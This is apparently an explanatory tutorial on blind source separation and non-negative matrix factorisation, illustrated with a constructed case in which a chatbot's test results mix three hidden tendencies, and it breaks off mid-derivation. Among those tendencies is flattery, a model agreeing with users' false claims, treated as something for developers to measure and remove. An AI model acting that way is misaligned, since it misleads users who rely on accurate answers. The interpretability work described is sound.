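# Separating mixed model behaviours into their sources without clean reference examples

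## What it means to unmix a behaviour

Unmixing, or source separation, means recovering a few underlying components from data that show them only in combination. Geologists unmix satellite images into minerals, and audio engineers unmix recordings into voices. The same task arises with neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and most other current AI. A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake may do so from a learned habit of pleasing people, from uncertainty about the facts, or from both. Its developers may have no clean reference examples, in which only one of these tendencies is at work. They then have to infer from the mixtures alone what the tendencies are and how much of each is present in each situation.

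### Three tendencies and three tests

A constructed case makes the task concrete. Suppose a developer gives a language model (a network that reads and writes text) the same three tests in many contexts, such as medical questions, legal questions and casual chat. The tests record how often the model agrees with a false claim, how often it refuses to answer, and how often it hedges. Suppose also that three hidden tendencies produce the results, each with its own rates:

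| | Flattery | Caution | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a false claim | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Refuses | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Hedges | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Under flattery alone, the model would agree with 90% of false claims, refuse 10% of requests and hedge in 20% of answers. These rates need not sum to one, because each comes from a separate test. But in every context, the observed rates are weighted averages of the rates for flattery, caution and doubt. The model would agree with 20% of false claims under caution alone and 10% under doubt alone, so if medical questions bring out 50% flattery, 30% caution and 20% doubt, its agreement rate on them is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.53. The same weights give 0.35 for refusal and 0.27 for hedging, and the developer sees only these three averages.

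In matrix form, this case is X = WH. Each column of X is an example, here the three test results from one context. Each column of W is a source, here the rates of one tendency, so W is the table above. Each column of H holds the mixing weights of one example, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With M measurements, N examples and K sources, X is M × N, W is M × K and H is K × N. Real data also contain noise, so *Polyhedral Unmixing* (2026), a paper on satellite images, writes the model as X = WH + E, where E is a small random error.

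The weights can be read as proportions because none is negative and the weights for each example sum to one. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies* (2026) justifies these constraints physically for images, since no material can cover a negative area and the signal from a pixel is the sum of the signals from the materials in it. A similar argument works for behaviour if the model follows a single tendency on each run. The rate of a behaviour over many runs is then the average of its rates under each tendency, weighted by how often the model follows that tendency.

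If the developer had clean references, W would be known and H could be found with simple algebra. For medical questions, this would mean solving three equations in three unknowns, which gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Without them, both W and H are unknown, and the problem is hard.

### The triangle

The three test results can serve as coordinates, so that each context is a point in a cube with axes for agreement, refusal and hedging. The three sources are also points in this cube. Each context is a weighted average of the sources, so it lies in the triangle with the sources at its corners. A context at a corner contains only one source, one along a side contains two, and one in the interior contains all three.

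With two sources the triangle becomes a line segment, and with four it becomes a tetrahedron. Mathematicians call these shapes simplexes. Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues (2012) write in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* that inferring the source matrix is equivalent to identifying the corners of the simplex. Once the corners are known, each example's position between them gives its weights.

### Why the mixtures alone do not settle the answer

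Take any invertible K-by-K matrix Q, that is, any Q with an inverse Q⁻¹ that undoes it. Then

X = WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H).

For any invertible matrix Q, the pair WQ and Q⁻¹H reproduces the data X exactly as well as W and H do. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) starts from this identity because it means that a factorisation without constraints never has a unique answer. More data does not help, since the identity holds for every X.

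Some choices of Q are harmless. If Q only reorders the columns of W, the sources come out in a different order, and a person still has to inspect them to decide which one to call flattery. Q may also only rescale the sources, for example by doubling one column of W and halving the matching row of H. Fu and colleagues describe both ambiguities as unavoidable but inconsequential in most applications. In the three-tendency case, the scale is fixed if the contexts vary enough, because halved weights would no longer sum to one.

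The harmful choices of Q blend the sources. Suppose that each column of WQ consists of 80% of one true source and 10% of each of the other two. The rival sources are then

- (0.75, 0.19, 0.24) in place of flattery,
- (0.26, 0.68, 0.17) in place of caution,
- (0.19, 0.33, 0.59) in place of doubt.

With these, the weights for medical questions become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the weighted average is still (0.53, 0.35, 0.27). Every entry is non-negative and the weights still sum to one, so neither constraint reveals the error. The same holds for any context that contains at least 10% of each tendency. A developer who accepted the rival answer would believe that flattery makes the model agree with 75% of false claims, when the true figure is 90%, and that its share in medical questions is 57% instead of 50%. Worse, an attempt to remove "flattery" would also remove some caution and doubt.

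In the picture, the rival sources are the corners of a smaller triangle inside the true one. Larger triangles also fit. One of them puts the corner for flattery at (0.975, 0.055, 0.18), moves the other two corners outwards in the same way, and keeps every rate between zero and one. No example could rule it out, because it contains the entire true triangle. Enough examples determine the triangle's plane, but locating the corners within that plane requires other information.

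Statisticians call the sources identifiable when the data, together with stated assumptions, determine them up to order and scale. Much of the theory of unmixing consists of finding assumptions strong enough to rule out every harmful Q but weak enough to hold for real data.

### Where the problem came from

In the early 1970s, Nalepka, Horwitz and colleagues studied the problem in satellite scans of farmland. *Classification of Spatially Unresolved Objects* considered scanners that would view patches of ground about 300 feet on a side. A patch on the boundary of a field might contain both corn and bare soil, and its spectrum (the light it reflects at each wavelength) would represent neither. They calculated that these boundary patches would cause an error of about 25% in the measured area of a square 110-acre field. To reduce this error, they estimated the proportion of each material in a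 patch. In a test on artificial mixtures of bare soil, weeds, alfalfa and barley, their estimates of the average proportions were off by at most 0.015.

That result depended on clean references, which Nalepka and colleagues had in the form of a spectrum for each material. They also noted that, even with clean references, if one material looks like a combination of two others, the triangle collapses towards a line and the proportions become impossible to determine accurately, even though each material is easy to recognise when pure. In the constructed case, this would happen if doubt had the rates (0.55, 0.45, 0.15), exactly halfway between flattery and caution. A context with those rates could be all doubt, or half flattery and half caution.

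*Spectral mixture modeling* (Adams, Smith and Johnson, 1986) applied unmixing to minerals, modelling an image from the Viking 1 lander on Mars as mixtures of dust, a grey rock and a coarse soil. It compared the image with laboratory spectra and treated shade as a further source. As shade shows, a source can be a nuisance that the investigator includes in the model only so that it does not distort the estimates of the other sources.

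Later work covered cases with less prior knowledge. *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods by what the analyst knows about the sources. Supervised methods take the sources as given, semi-supervised methods choose them from a library of candidates, and blind methods estimate sources and weights together. The three-tendency case is a blind problem because it has no clean references.

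Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates X by WH with no negative entry in either factor, developed alongside this work. Fu and colleagues trace some of its key concepts to geoscience in the 1960s, and that of "positive matrix factorization" to a 1994 analytical chemistry paper by Paatero and others. NMF became widely known in 1999, when Lee and Seung applied it to photographs of faces and obtained sources that looked like noses, ears and eyes.

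Signal processing reached the blind problem separately. *Separation of sources* (Jutten, 2024) traces the work to conversations with neuroscientists in 1982 about how vertebrates sense movement. Two kinds of nerve fibre run from the muscles to the brain, and each carries a mixture of a joint's position and speed. Jutten, Hérault and Ans asked whether they could recover position and speed from the two mixtures without knowing the proportions. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Jutten and Comon's 2010 handbook, instead dates the first formulation to 1984. The first algorithm followed in 1985, and in *Preface to ICA* Sejnowski recalls Hérault and Jutten separating two signals in a demonstration at a meeting in Utah in 1986. There was still no proof that the method had to work. Comon gave conditions for identifiability in 1991, and in full in 1994. The textbook example is now a room in which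 several people talk at once while several microphones record.

The two fields describe the same equation in different words:

| Term used here | Remote sensing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Example (a column of X) | Pixel | What all the microphones record at one instant |
| Source (a column of W) | Endmember | Column of the mixing matrix: how strongly one voice reaches each microphone |
| Mixing weights (a column of H) | Abundances | Values of the separate voices at that instant |
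| Pure example | Pure pixel | An instant at which one person talks alone |

Here, "source" means a column of W, whereas in signal processing it usually means the voice itself as it changes over time, which is a row of H.

What counts as one source also depends on the purpose. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues give the example of a brick pavement with mortar between the bricks and two kinds of plant in the cracks. An analyst looking for an invasive plant needs two plant sources, while another may need only one source for plants and one for brick. Similarly, a developer could treat flattery as a single source, or split it into agreement with a user's opinions and praise for a user's work if there is a reason to tell them apart.

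### Activations and neurons

The equation used for test results also applies to what happens inside a network. A language model divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, writes this total as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The terms of this sum are the outputs of the network's parts, and one part may contribute to many behaviours. To find the tendencies, an analyst can instead make each activation a column of X. M is then in the thousands, whereas it was 3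 for the three tests.

Researchers loosely call each number in the vector a neuron, and a single neuron often stands for more than one thing. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and if changing its value affects the behaviour connected with each. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three concepts as directions at equal angles in the plane. Each neuron then has to help represent at least two of the concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains unproven in large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each concept to have its own. Whatever the cause, the value of a polysemantic neuron mixes several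 concepts, much as the result of the refusal test mixes the effects of caution, doubt and flattery.

### What can stand in for clean references

Six kinds of assumption can do the work of the missing references, alone or in combination.

- Pure examples: if every source has at least one example to itself, the corners of the triangle are already among the data, and the task is to find them.
- Pure outcomes: a measurement that only one source can make non-zero reveals that source even inside a mixture, although the three-tendency case has no such measurement, since all nine rates are above zero.
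- Non-negativity with spread: the rival answers above show that non-negativity is too weak by itself, but it can suffice when the examples spread widely enough towards the edges of the simplex.
- Small volume: among all the simplexes that contain the data, the analyst picks the smallest, an idea that Bioucas-Dias and colleagues credit to Craig.
- Independence: the amount of one source in an example carries no information about the amounts of the others, an assumption that *Spectral Variability Aware Blind Hyperspectral Image Unmixing Based on Convex Geometry* (2019) rejects for pixels and that proportions violate in general, because more of one leaves less room for the rest.
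- Sparsity: each example contains only a few of the possible sources, which Jutten calls the key to separating more sources than there are measurements.

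## Choosing the measurements, the mixing law and the number of sources

All six assumptions concern a matrix X that already exists. To build it, an analyst has to decide what to record for each example. Most methods also need a rule for how the sources combine and a value for K.

### What to put in the columns of X

The simplest choice is a battery of tests, as in the three-tendency case. It works on any chatbot, because it needs only the answers. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used sets of 1,000 questions that ask a model whether it would say a given statement. "Yes" matched the personality under study for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general habit of saying yes could not be mistaken for the personality. They also read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly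 from the model. An analyst who has to count answers instead faces sampling error. For a rate of 0.53 measured over 100 runs, the standard error is about 0.05.

A battery of tests can only reveal tendencies that change its results, and the number of tests limits the number of sources, K. A simplex with K corners needs K − 1 dimensions, so three tests allow at most four sources. Even a four-source model could not be checked with three tests, because almost any cloud of points in a cube fits inside some tetrahedron. The analyst therefore needs many more tests than suspected sources.

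If output probabilities are available, each column can hold the probabilities, or log probabilities, of many continuations of one prompt. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, paired up to 10,000 text fragments with as many continuations and measured 50 likely next tokens for each pair, giving up to 500,000 measurements per fragment. Researchers using such data don't have to decide in advance which behaviours matter. But the data record wording, so two flattering answers in different words count as different outcomes, and the largest sources may be topics or styles.

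Measuring activations requires access to the inside of the network, but activations can contain information that never appears in an answer. They can also mislead, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, caution that a network does not necessarily use a feature just because people can describe it well in words. Activations can be negative, which rules out methods that need non-negative data.

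The last option is to subtract the activations on one input from those on another that differs in the behaviour under study. Whatever the two inputs share, such as topic and language, largely cancels. Researchers often average these differences, for example by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones. For unmixing, it is better to keep each pair's difference as a separate column, because averaging over all pairs leaves only one mixture. A tendency that is equally strong in both inputs also cancels, so this method cannot detect it. If the inputs differ in two tendencies, each difference mixes both.

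### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

For rates, X = WH holds if the model follows one tendency on each run, but two tendencies may act together on the same answer.

Suppose one tendency alone would make a model agree with a claim 99% of the time, and another alone would make it agree 20% of the time. If the model follows each on half of its runs, it agrees (99 + 20)/2 = 59.5% of the time. Now suppose instead that both tendencies act on every run by raising or lowering the model's logit for agreeing, an internal score that the model converts to a probability in its last step. For a choice between two answers, the difference between their logits is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of agreeing. The log-odds are 4.60 for 99% and −1.39 for 20%. Their average is 1.60, which corresponds to a probability of about 83%.

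The choice of mixing law changes the estimated weights. An analyst who observes 83% and wrongly assumes that probabilities average will estimate the first tendency's weight at 80%, when the true weight is 50%. If probabilities do average but the analyst assumes the other law, an observed 59.5% will give an estimate of 30%, when the true weight is again 50%.

A good fit does not rule out such a mistake. When flattery and caution are mixed equally, averaging probabilities gives rates of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15 for agreement, refusal and hedging, while averaging log-odds gives 0.60, 0.40 and 0.14. If the sources actually mix by averaging log-odds but the developer assumes they mix by averaging probabilities, a mixture of 57% flattery and 43% caution reproduces the agreement and refusal rates almost exactly and misses the hedging rate by only 0.014. The developer would need more than 2,000 runs to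 distinguish that gap from sampling error.

If mixing averages the log-odds, converting every rate to log-odds before factorising solves the problem. But log-odds can be negative, and they are infinite for rates of zero or one, so a measurement that only one source can make non-zero loses its special role.

Two results suggest that the logarithmic scale suits language models. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) reports significantly more structure in logits than in raw probabilities. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses steering vectors, which are directions added to activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In its simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, so its effect is additive on the log scale. Which mixing law holds in a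 given case still has to be tested.

### Testing whether contributions add

A basic test compares a model's behaviour under neither influence, each influence alone, and both together. Suppose the model agrees with false claims 10% of the time under neither influence and 30% under either one alone. Adding the changes in probability predicts 50% under both, whereas adding the changes in log-odds predicts 62%.

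Bigelow and colleagues tested addition of log-odds on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They combined a steering vector of strength m with N example exchanges in the prompt, all showing the target personality, and fitted

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where a, b, γ and α are constants. The steering term and the example term simply add. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five personalities. The formula failed at large steering strengths, and on some other models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at all. Both influences also pushed towards the same yes-or-no concept, so the result does not establish that two different tendencies blend in this way.

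Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) give some evidence for averaging probabilities in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. They trained a small network on tasks such as "output the second character" and "output the sixth character", one task per prompt, and then gave it prompts with examples of two tasks. Its output probabilities roughly followed the share of examples for each task. Both laws predict this when the shares are equal, but their predictions differ when the shares are unequal. If each task alone would give its own answer 99% of the time and the other task's answer 1%, the answer to a task with 75% of the examples would appear about 75% of the time under averaged probabilities and 91% under averaged log-odds. Large pretrained models did not follow the shares. With equal numbers of examples, GPT-3.5 gave much more probability to naming a country's capital than to naming its continent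 or capitalising its name. This result doesn't show which law those models follow, because the weight they gave each task need not equal its share of the examples.

The same kind of test works on activations. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". The baseline persona was "a thoughtful person", and the baseline task was to advise someone facing a difficult decision. This gives four prompts for each combination. Let h be the activation in the residual stream, the usual name for the running total of layer outputs. With B for baseline, X for the persona and Y for the task, the effects are

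Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB, Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB, Δ_XY = h_XY − h_BB,

and the interaction is Δ_XY − Δ_X − Δ_Y. It is zero if the two contributions add exactly.

The interaction was not negligible in size, but Δ_X + Δ_Y pointed in roughly the same direction as Δ_XY. At layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, the median cosine between them was 0.87 for the last token of the prompt (1 would mean the same direction). Xu then replaced the actual activation with the additive prediction h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y and used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how much the probabilities of the next ten tokens changed. Xu uses 0.1 as the mark for an essentially unchanged output. Over 12 combinations, the median was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.37 at layer 14 and 1.37 at layer 18. For the first two generated tokens, the medians were still below 0.1 at layer 14, at about 0.05 and 0.06. Two Qwen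 models showed a similar pattern, as did a larger set of 48 combinations with longer personas, run on Gemma and the smaller Qwen model.

However, a small change in output is weak evidence of additivity if the replaced activation has little influence anyway, and one of Xu's own checks suggests that this is a problem. In 24 longer answers, at least one word typical of the persona appeared in 67% of cases without intervention, 58% with the additive prediction, and 63% with the persona's contribution subtracted altogether. Only deleting the persona from the prompt made a large difference, reducing the figure to 4%. The model can evidently still use the persona's description in the prompt while it generates the answer. Inserting the additive prediction into a prompt without the persona also did little, lowering the median KL divergence from the intended output from 3.05 to 2.84. Even the true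 activation lowered it only to 2.64. So persona and task contributions approximately add at particular places in these small models, but those places account for little of the persona's effect on a whole answer.

### When weights need not sum to one

Weights can be required to sum to one if they are shares of a fixed whole, such as the area of a pixel or the runs of a model that always follows exactly one of the K tendencies. Weights on activations are not shares of a fixed whole, since a network may represent flattery and doubt both strongly or both weakly. The constraint can also fail for rates. If half of the runs in a context trigger no tendency and produce none of the three behaviours, every rate halves. The rates for the medical questions in the three-tendency case would fall from (0.53, 0.35, 0.27) to (0.265, 0.175, 0.135), which lies outside the triangle.

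In general, each example then has an intensity ψ:

x = ψ(a₁s₁ + … + a_K s_K),

where the a's are proportions and the s's are sources. Changing ψ moves the example along a line through the origin. Together, these lines turn the triangle into a cone with its tip at the origin and one source along each edge.

One remedy is to drop the sum-to-one constraint, find non-negative weights, and divide them by their total. For the halved medical questions, the weights are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Their total, 0.5, is the intensity, and dividing by it restores the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This assumes that W is known at its correct scale. When W is unknown, so is the scale of each source, and a statement like "50% flattery" is meaningful only once the analyst has defined one unit of each source.

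Another remedy is to remove intensity before searching for sources. Perspective projection divides each example x by its inner product with a fixed vector u. If u is (1, 1, 1), this divides the three rates by their sum, and the medical questions become (0.46, 0.30, 0.23) whether or not their rates were halved. *Spectral Variability Aware Blind Hyperspectral Image Unmixing Based on Convex Geometry* proves that the projection turns the cone back into a simplex. It also warns about faint examples, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies their noise and can make them look like corners. For activations, choosing u takes particular care, because an inner product whose terms have mixed signs may be zero or negative.

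A third option keeps the sum-to-one constraint and adds a source whose rates are all zero, much as Adams and colleagues did with shade.

### When a source changes between examples

The sources may also vary from example to example. A plant's spectrum changes with its chlorophyll, and a chatbot may flatter users by agreeing with them in political conversations and by praising them in conversations about poetry. Remote sensing researchers call this spectral variability. W in the equation then differs between examples, and without restrictions on how it differs, the problem has no unique answer.

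The weakest restriction lets each source have its own intensity in each example. The data still lie in a cone, but they determine only the product of a source's intensity and its proportion. They therefore can't distinguish a larger proportion of flattery from more intense flattery without a further assumption, such as that all sources in an example share one intensity.

If the sources change in shape as well, the analyst can represent each by a bundle of versions. To build the bundles, the analyst usually draws random subsets of the examples, extracts K candidate sources from each, and groups all the candidates by the angles between them, which do not depend on intensity. This works if every subset contains a nearly pure example of every source. Alternatively, the analyst can use a statistical model that gives each source a reference version and penalises departures from it. The reference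 should then lie near the middle of the source's versions, whereas a search for corners would return the most extreme version.

### Estimating the number of sources

The singular value decomposition writes X as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row, in decreasing order of size; these sizes are the singular values. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (Vu Thanh, 2024) starts from the Eckart–Young theorem, by which the first K terms give the best rank-K approximation in squared error. The terms can help to count the sources, though they are not the sources themselves. In noise-free data, exactly K singular values are non-zero if no source is a combination of the others and no row of weights is a combination of the other rows. If the weights also sum to one and the analyst first subtracts the average example, only K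 − 1 are non-zero. Noise makes the rest non-zero too, so the analyst looks for a sharp drop in the singular values.

The count of non-zero singular values can be too low or too high. If doubt lies exactly halfway between flattery and caution, the count is two although there are three sources. The count also cannot exceed M, so it is too low when sources outnumber measurements, as they do for the sparse dictionaries that researchers fit to activations. A wrong mixing law or varying sources raise the count, which then gives only an upper bound on K.

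Real language models may show no sharp drop in singular values. Golowich and colleagues found that the singular values of their matrices follow a power law, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) and α about 0.54 for the model OLMo-7B. At that α, each doubling of i lowers the singular value by about 31%, whatever the starting i. For such data, K depends on how much error the analyst will accept. Golowich and colleagues measured that error as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the approximation's, which is easier to interpret than a squared error in logits.

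Held-out error is a more direct check. Error on the fitted data keeps falling as K grows, because extra sources can fit noise. So the analyst hides some entries of X, fits W and H to the rest, and predicts the hidden entries from WH. The prediction error usually falls until K is large enough, then levels off or rises. Hiding whole examples is less informative if the analyst then uses all the measurements in those examples to find their weights, because the error is then measured on data used in the fit.

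Agreement between runs is another check. The analyst repeats the factorisation from different random starts, or on different halves of the examples, and matches the sources by similarity, because their order is arbitrary. Sources that fit noise tend to change from one half to the other. But sources that agree can still be wrong, because a method biased towards small triangles will return the same wrong triangle every time. Runs can also disagree at the right K if the assumptions allow several answers.

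### Merged and split sources

When K is too small, sources merge. Suppose that most contexts contain caution and doubt in a ratio of 3 to 2. With K = 2, the method may return flattery and a blend of caution and doubt with rates of 0.16, 0.60 and 0.34. The developer can detect the blend from the errors, because in contexts with relatively more caution, the model refuses more and hedges less than the fit predicts. If the ratio were 3 to 2 in every context, two sources would fit perfectly, and the developer could separate caution from doubt only by finding new contexts with a different ratio or by using outside knowledge.

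When K is too large, a source splits. The method might return two near-copies of flattery, with agreement rates of 0.92 and 0.88. Their combined weight in each context stays about the same from run to run, but the split between them changes. The extra source barely improves the prediction of hidden entries. Dictionaries can fail in a similar way. Shi and colleagues note that a dictionary may score well on standard evaluations while splitting a single feature into several.

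Some splits are real, however. If one copy of flattery appears mainly in political conversations and the other in conversations about poetry, and the same split appears again in new data, the source probably varies between contexts.

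## When some examples are pure: finding them

An analyst who has X, a mixing law and a value for K can start looking for the sources. They are easiest to find when some examples contain only one source. Unlike clean references, these pure examples don't have to be identified in advance.

### The pure-pixel assumption

The assumption is that every source k has at least one pure example j, meaning that x_j = w_k. That example has mixing weight one for source k and zero for all the others, so the columns of H include every column of the K × K identity matrix. Remote sensing researchers call this the pure-pixel assumption, and NMF researchers call such data separable. Gillis and Vavasis (2012), in *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, use a slightly looser definition that lets each source equal an example up to a scaling factor, so a faint example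 also counts if it is pure.

In the three-tendency case, the assumption holds if one context brings out only flattery, another only caution and a third only doubt. The developer doesn't know which contexts these are, but every other context lies in the triangle they form. So the sources are the columns of X at the corners of that triangle.

This rules out both rival triangles that fitted the three-tendency data earlier. The smaller one fails because the pure contexts lie outside it. The larger one still contains all the data, but no example sits at its corners. The remaining task is to find K columns among N. Gillis (2013) points out in *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* that NMF is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Fast algorithms do exist for separable data.

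The assumption concerns only the weights. The entries of X and W may be negative, so the same methods can work on activations.

### Looking for corners

Three older methods from remote sensing remain standard, and *Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) still names them as the typical choices.

The pixel purity index projects all the examples onto a random direction and records which two land at the extremes. An example's position along that direction is a weighted average of the sources' positions, so no mixture can land beyond the outermost source. The analyst repeats this for many directions, counts how often each example is extreme, and keeps the examples with the highest counts. In the three-tendency case, pure flattery would be extreme for about 74% of directions, pure caution for 64% and pure doubt for 62%. Flattery scores highest because its corner is the sharpest. The percentages add up to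 200% because each direction has two extremes.

Gillis and Vavasis list several weaknesses of this index. It can miss a blunt corner if it uses too few directions. If ten contexts are almost pure flattery, they share the 74%, so a single odd context elsewhere may outscore each of them. Even slight noise can push a mixture out past its neighbours, so it begins to collect counts.

Vertex component analysis needs far fewer projections. *On Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Ma, 2021) explains that it also starts from a random direction, but each later direction is perpendicular to all the sources found so far. Those sources then project to zero, so the next extreme example has to be a new source, and K projections are enough to find K sources. The directions are still random, so noisy data can give a different answer on each run.

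N-FINDR searches for the K examples that form the simplex of largest volume. It usually starts from K arbitrary examples and swaps one for another whenever the swap increases the volume. This works because the volume of the chosen examples' simplex is |det H_J| times the volume of the true simplex, where H_J is the K × K matrix of the chosen examples' weights. When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, |det H_J| is at most one, and it equals one only if the chosen examples are pure and each comes from a different source. For example, a triangle of medical questions, pure caution and pure doubt has half the area of the true triangle, because medical questions contain 50% flattery.

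### The successive projection algorithm

The successive projection algorithm (SPA) involves no randomness and comes with a guarantee for noisy data. It works as follows.

1. Make a working copy R of the data matrix X.
2. Compute the squared length of each column of R, which is the sum of its squared entries, and pick the longest column, r. In a tie, pick the column that is longer in X.
3. Subtract from every column of R its component along r. In matrix form, R becomes (I − rrᵀ/‖r‖²)R, where I is the identity matrix. The column just picked becomes zero.
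4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K picks. If K is unknown, stop when the longest remaining column is no longer than the noise.
5. Take the picked columns of the original X as the sources, and find the mixing weights of all the examples by least squares with non-negative weights.

Suppose the three-tendency data include a pure context for each tendency. The squared lengths are then:

| Context | At the start | After removing flattery | After removing caution too |
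|---|---|---|---|
| Pure flattery | **0.86** | 0 | 0 |
| Pure caution | 0.69 | **0.60** | 0 |
| Pure doubt | 0.59 | 0.51 | **0.41** |
| Medical questions | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

SPA picks flattery first, then caution, then doubt. After the third subtraction every column is zero, which confirms that three sources are enough. The last step gives medical questions their correct weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

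The proof by Gillis and Vavasis uses the fact that a weighted average of several different points is always shorter than the longest of them, so the longest example must be pure. Subtraction changes the sources but not H. Each remaining column is therefore still the same weighted average of what is left of the sources, and the argument applies again.

The proof also works when weights sum to less than one, so the medical questions with halved rates would cause no trouble, because their vectors are shorter than the originals. Examples of unusually high intensity are a problem, since SPA may pick a mixture merely because its vector is long. Intensity varies freely in activations, so the analyst has to remove it first, for instance by perspective projection.

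SPA is also fast. Gillis and Vavasis used it with K = 15 to process an image of 47,750 pixels and 188 wavelengths in less than half a second on a laptop.

### Noise and similar behaviours

Real rates contain sampling error, so even a pure context only approximates its source. Let ε be the length of the largest error vector in any example, and let κ be the condition number of W, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, σ. A large κ means that some source is nearly a combination of the others, or that the sources differ greatly in length. Mizutani (2018), in *Robustness Analysis of Preconditioned Successive Projection Algorithm*, restates the theorem of Gillis and Vavasis in these terms. If K is at least 2 and

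ε < min(1/(2√(K − 1)), 1/4) · σ/(1 + 80κ²),

then SPA returns one example for each source, at a distance of at most (1 + 80κ²)ε from it. The error is thus of the order of the noise times the squared condition number.

In the three-tendency case, σ is 0.55 and κ² is 4.3, so the theorem only covers noise below about 0.0004. A developer would need more than a million runs per context to measure the rates that precisely. But this is a worst-case guarantee, and SPA can tolerate much more noise. A context with 90% flattery and 10% caution has length 0.87, against 0.93 for pure flattery. Noise would have to change the difference between the two lengths by 0.06 for SPA to pick the mixed context first, and that pick would still be mostly flattery.

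The constant 80 may be larger than necessary, but the error can indeed grow with κ². *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm* (Barbarino and Gillis, 2024) constructs data with three or more sources for which this happens as early as the second pick. It also proves that the error grows only with κ for the first pick, and for every pick when there are just two sources.

This matters most when two behaviours resemble each other. Suppose the third tendency is politeness instead of doubt, with rates of 0.8 for agreement, 0.1 for refusal and 0.3 for hedging, which are close to the rates for flattery (0.9, 0.1 and 0.2). κ rises from 2.1 to 15, which makes the error bound about 53 times larger and the tolerated noise more than 300 times smaller. This happens because pure politeness has a remaining length of only 0.12 after SPA has removed flattery and caution, compared with 0.64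 for pure doubt. With 100 runs per context, the sampling error of a rate can be 0.05, so among a few hundred contexts, some that contain no politeness would probably have a remaining length as large as that of pure politeness.

Preconditioning reduces the problem. Before running SPA, the analyst multiplies the data by a matrix that makes the sources nearly perpendicular and equally long. This matrix can be found by fitting the smallest ellipsoid, centred at the origin, that contains all the examples, or it can be built from the output of a first run of SPA. Barbarino and Gillis report that both methods reduce the error from order κ²ε to order κε. However, Mizutani cautions that the multiplication can also amplify the noise. For flattery and politeness, it may help more to add a test on which they differ, such as how often the model praises bad work.

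### Outliers and dependent sources

SPA selects extreme examples, so a faulty measurement can easily distort its results. Suppose a filter outside the model blocks every answer in one context. The rates there are (0, 1, 0), with a squared length of 1, so SPA picks this context before flattery.

Gillis and Vavasis propose a way to handle up to t outliers. The analyst extracts K + t candidates, computes each candidate's weight in every example, and keeps the K candidates with the largest total weight. Outliers have low totals because, unlike real sources, they explain little besides themselves. The method requires at least K + t measurements, so a developer with three tests and three sources can't allow for even one outlier. It also discards any real source that appears in only one context, so a person should look at the discarded candidates if the investigation concerns rare behaviour.

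SPA also cannot find every source when the sources are linearly dependent, because each pick removes one dimension and so it cannot return more sources than the rank of W. If the analyst has subtracted the average example from the data, the rank is at most K − 1 and SPA misses a source. Barbarino and Gillis describe a fix due to Arora and others, which subtracts the first picked example itself from every column, instead of only each column's component along it. This recovers one more source if the weights sum to one.

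Gillis's variant of SPA handles more cases, such as four sources at the corners of a square, because it requires non-negative weights when it subtracts the sources already found. But no variant can recognise a source that is an average of the others.

### Archetypal analysis

SPA takes each source from a single example, including that example's noise, whereas archetypal analysis uses a weighted average of examples for each source. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 1994 paper by Cutler and Breiman. That work grew out of ozone simulations that took about 24 hours of computing per simulated day, so the researchers could simulate only a few days and wanted these to represent the rest.

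In the notation used here, the method sets W = XC and minimises the squared error

‖X − XCH‖²,

where the columns of both C and H are non-negative and sum to one. C says which examples make up each source, and H says how much of each source every example contains. The usual algorithm alternates between them, improving H with C held constant and then C with H held constant. Each half is a convex problem, so it has no false minima, but the joint problem is not convex. A run can therefore stop at a poor solution, and the analyst should try several starting points.

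With more than one source, the best fit places them on the boundary of the data, unless there are enough sources to fit every example exactly. It can never place them outside. To see why, let W* be the matrix of true sources and H* the true weights, so that X = W*H* without noise. Then

XC = W*(H*C),

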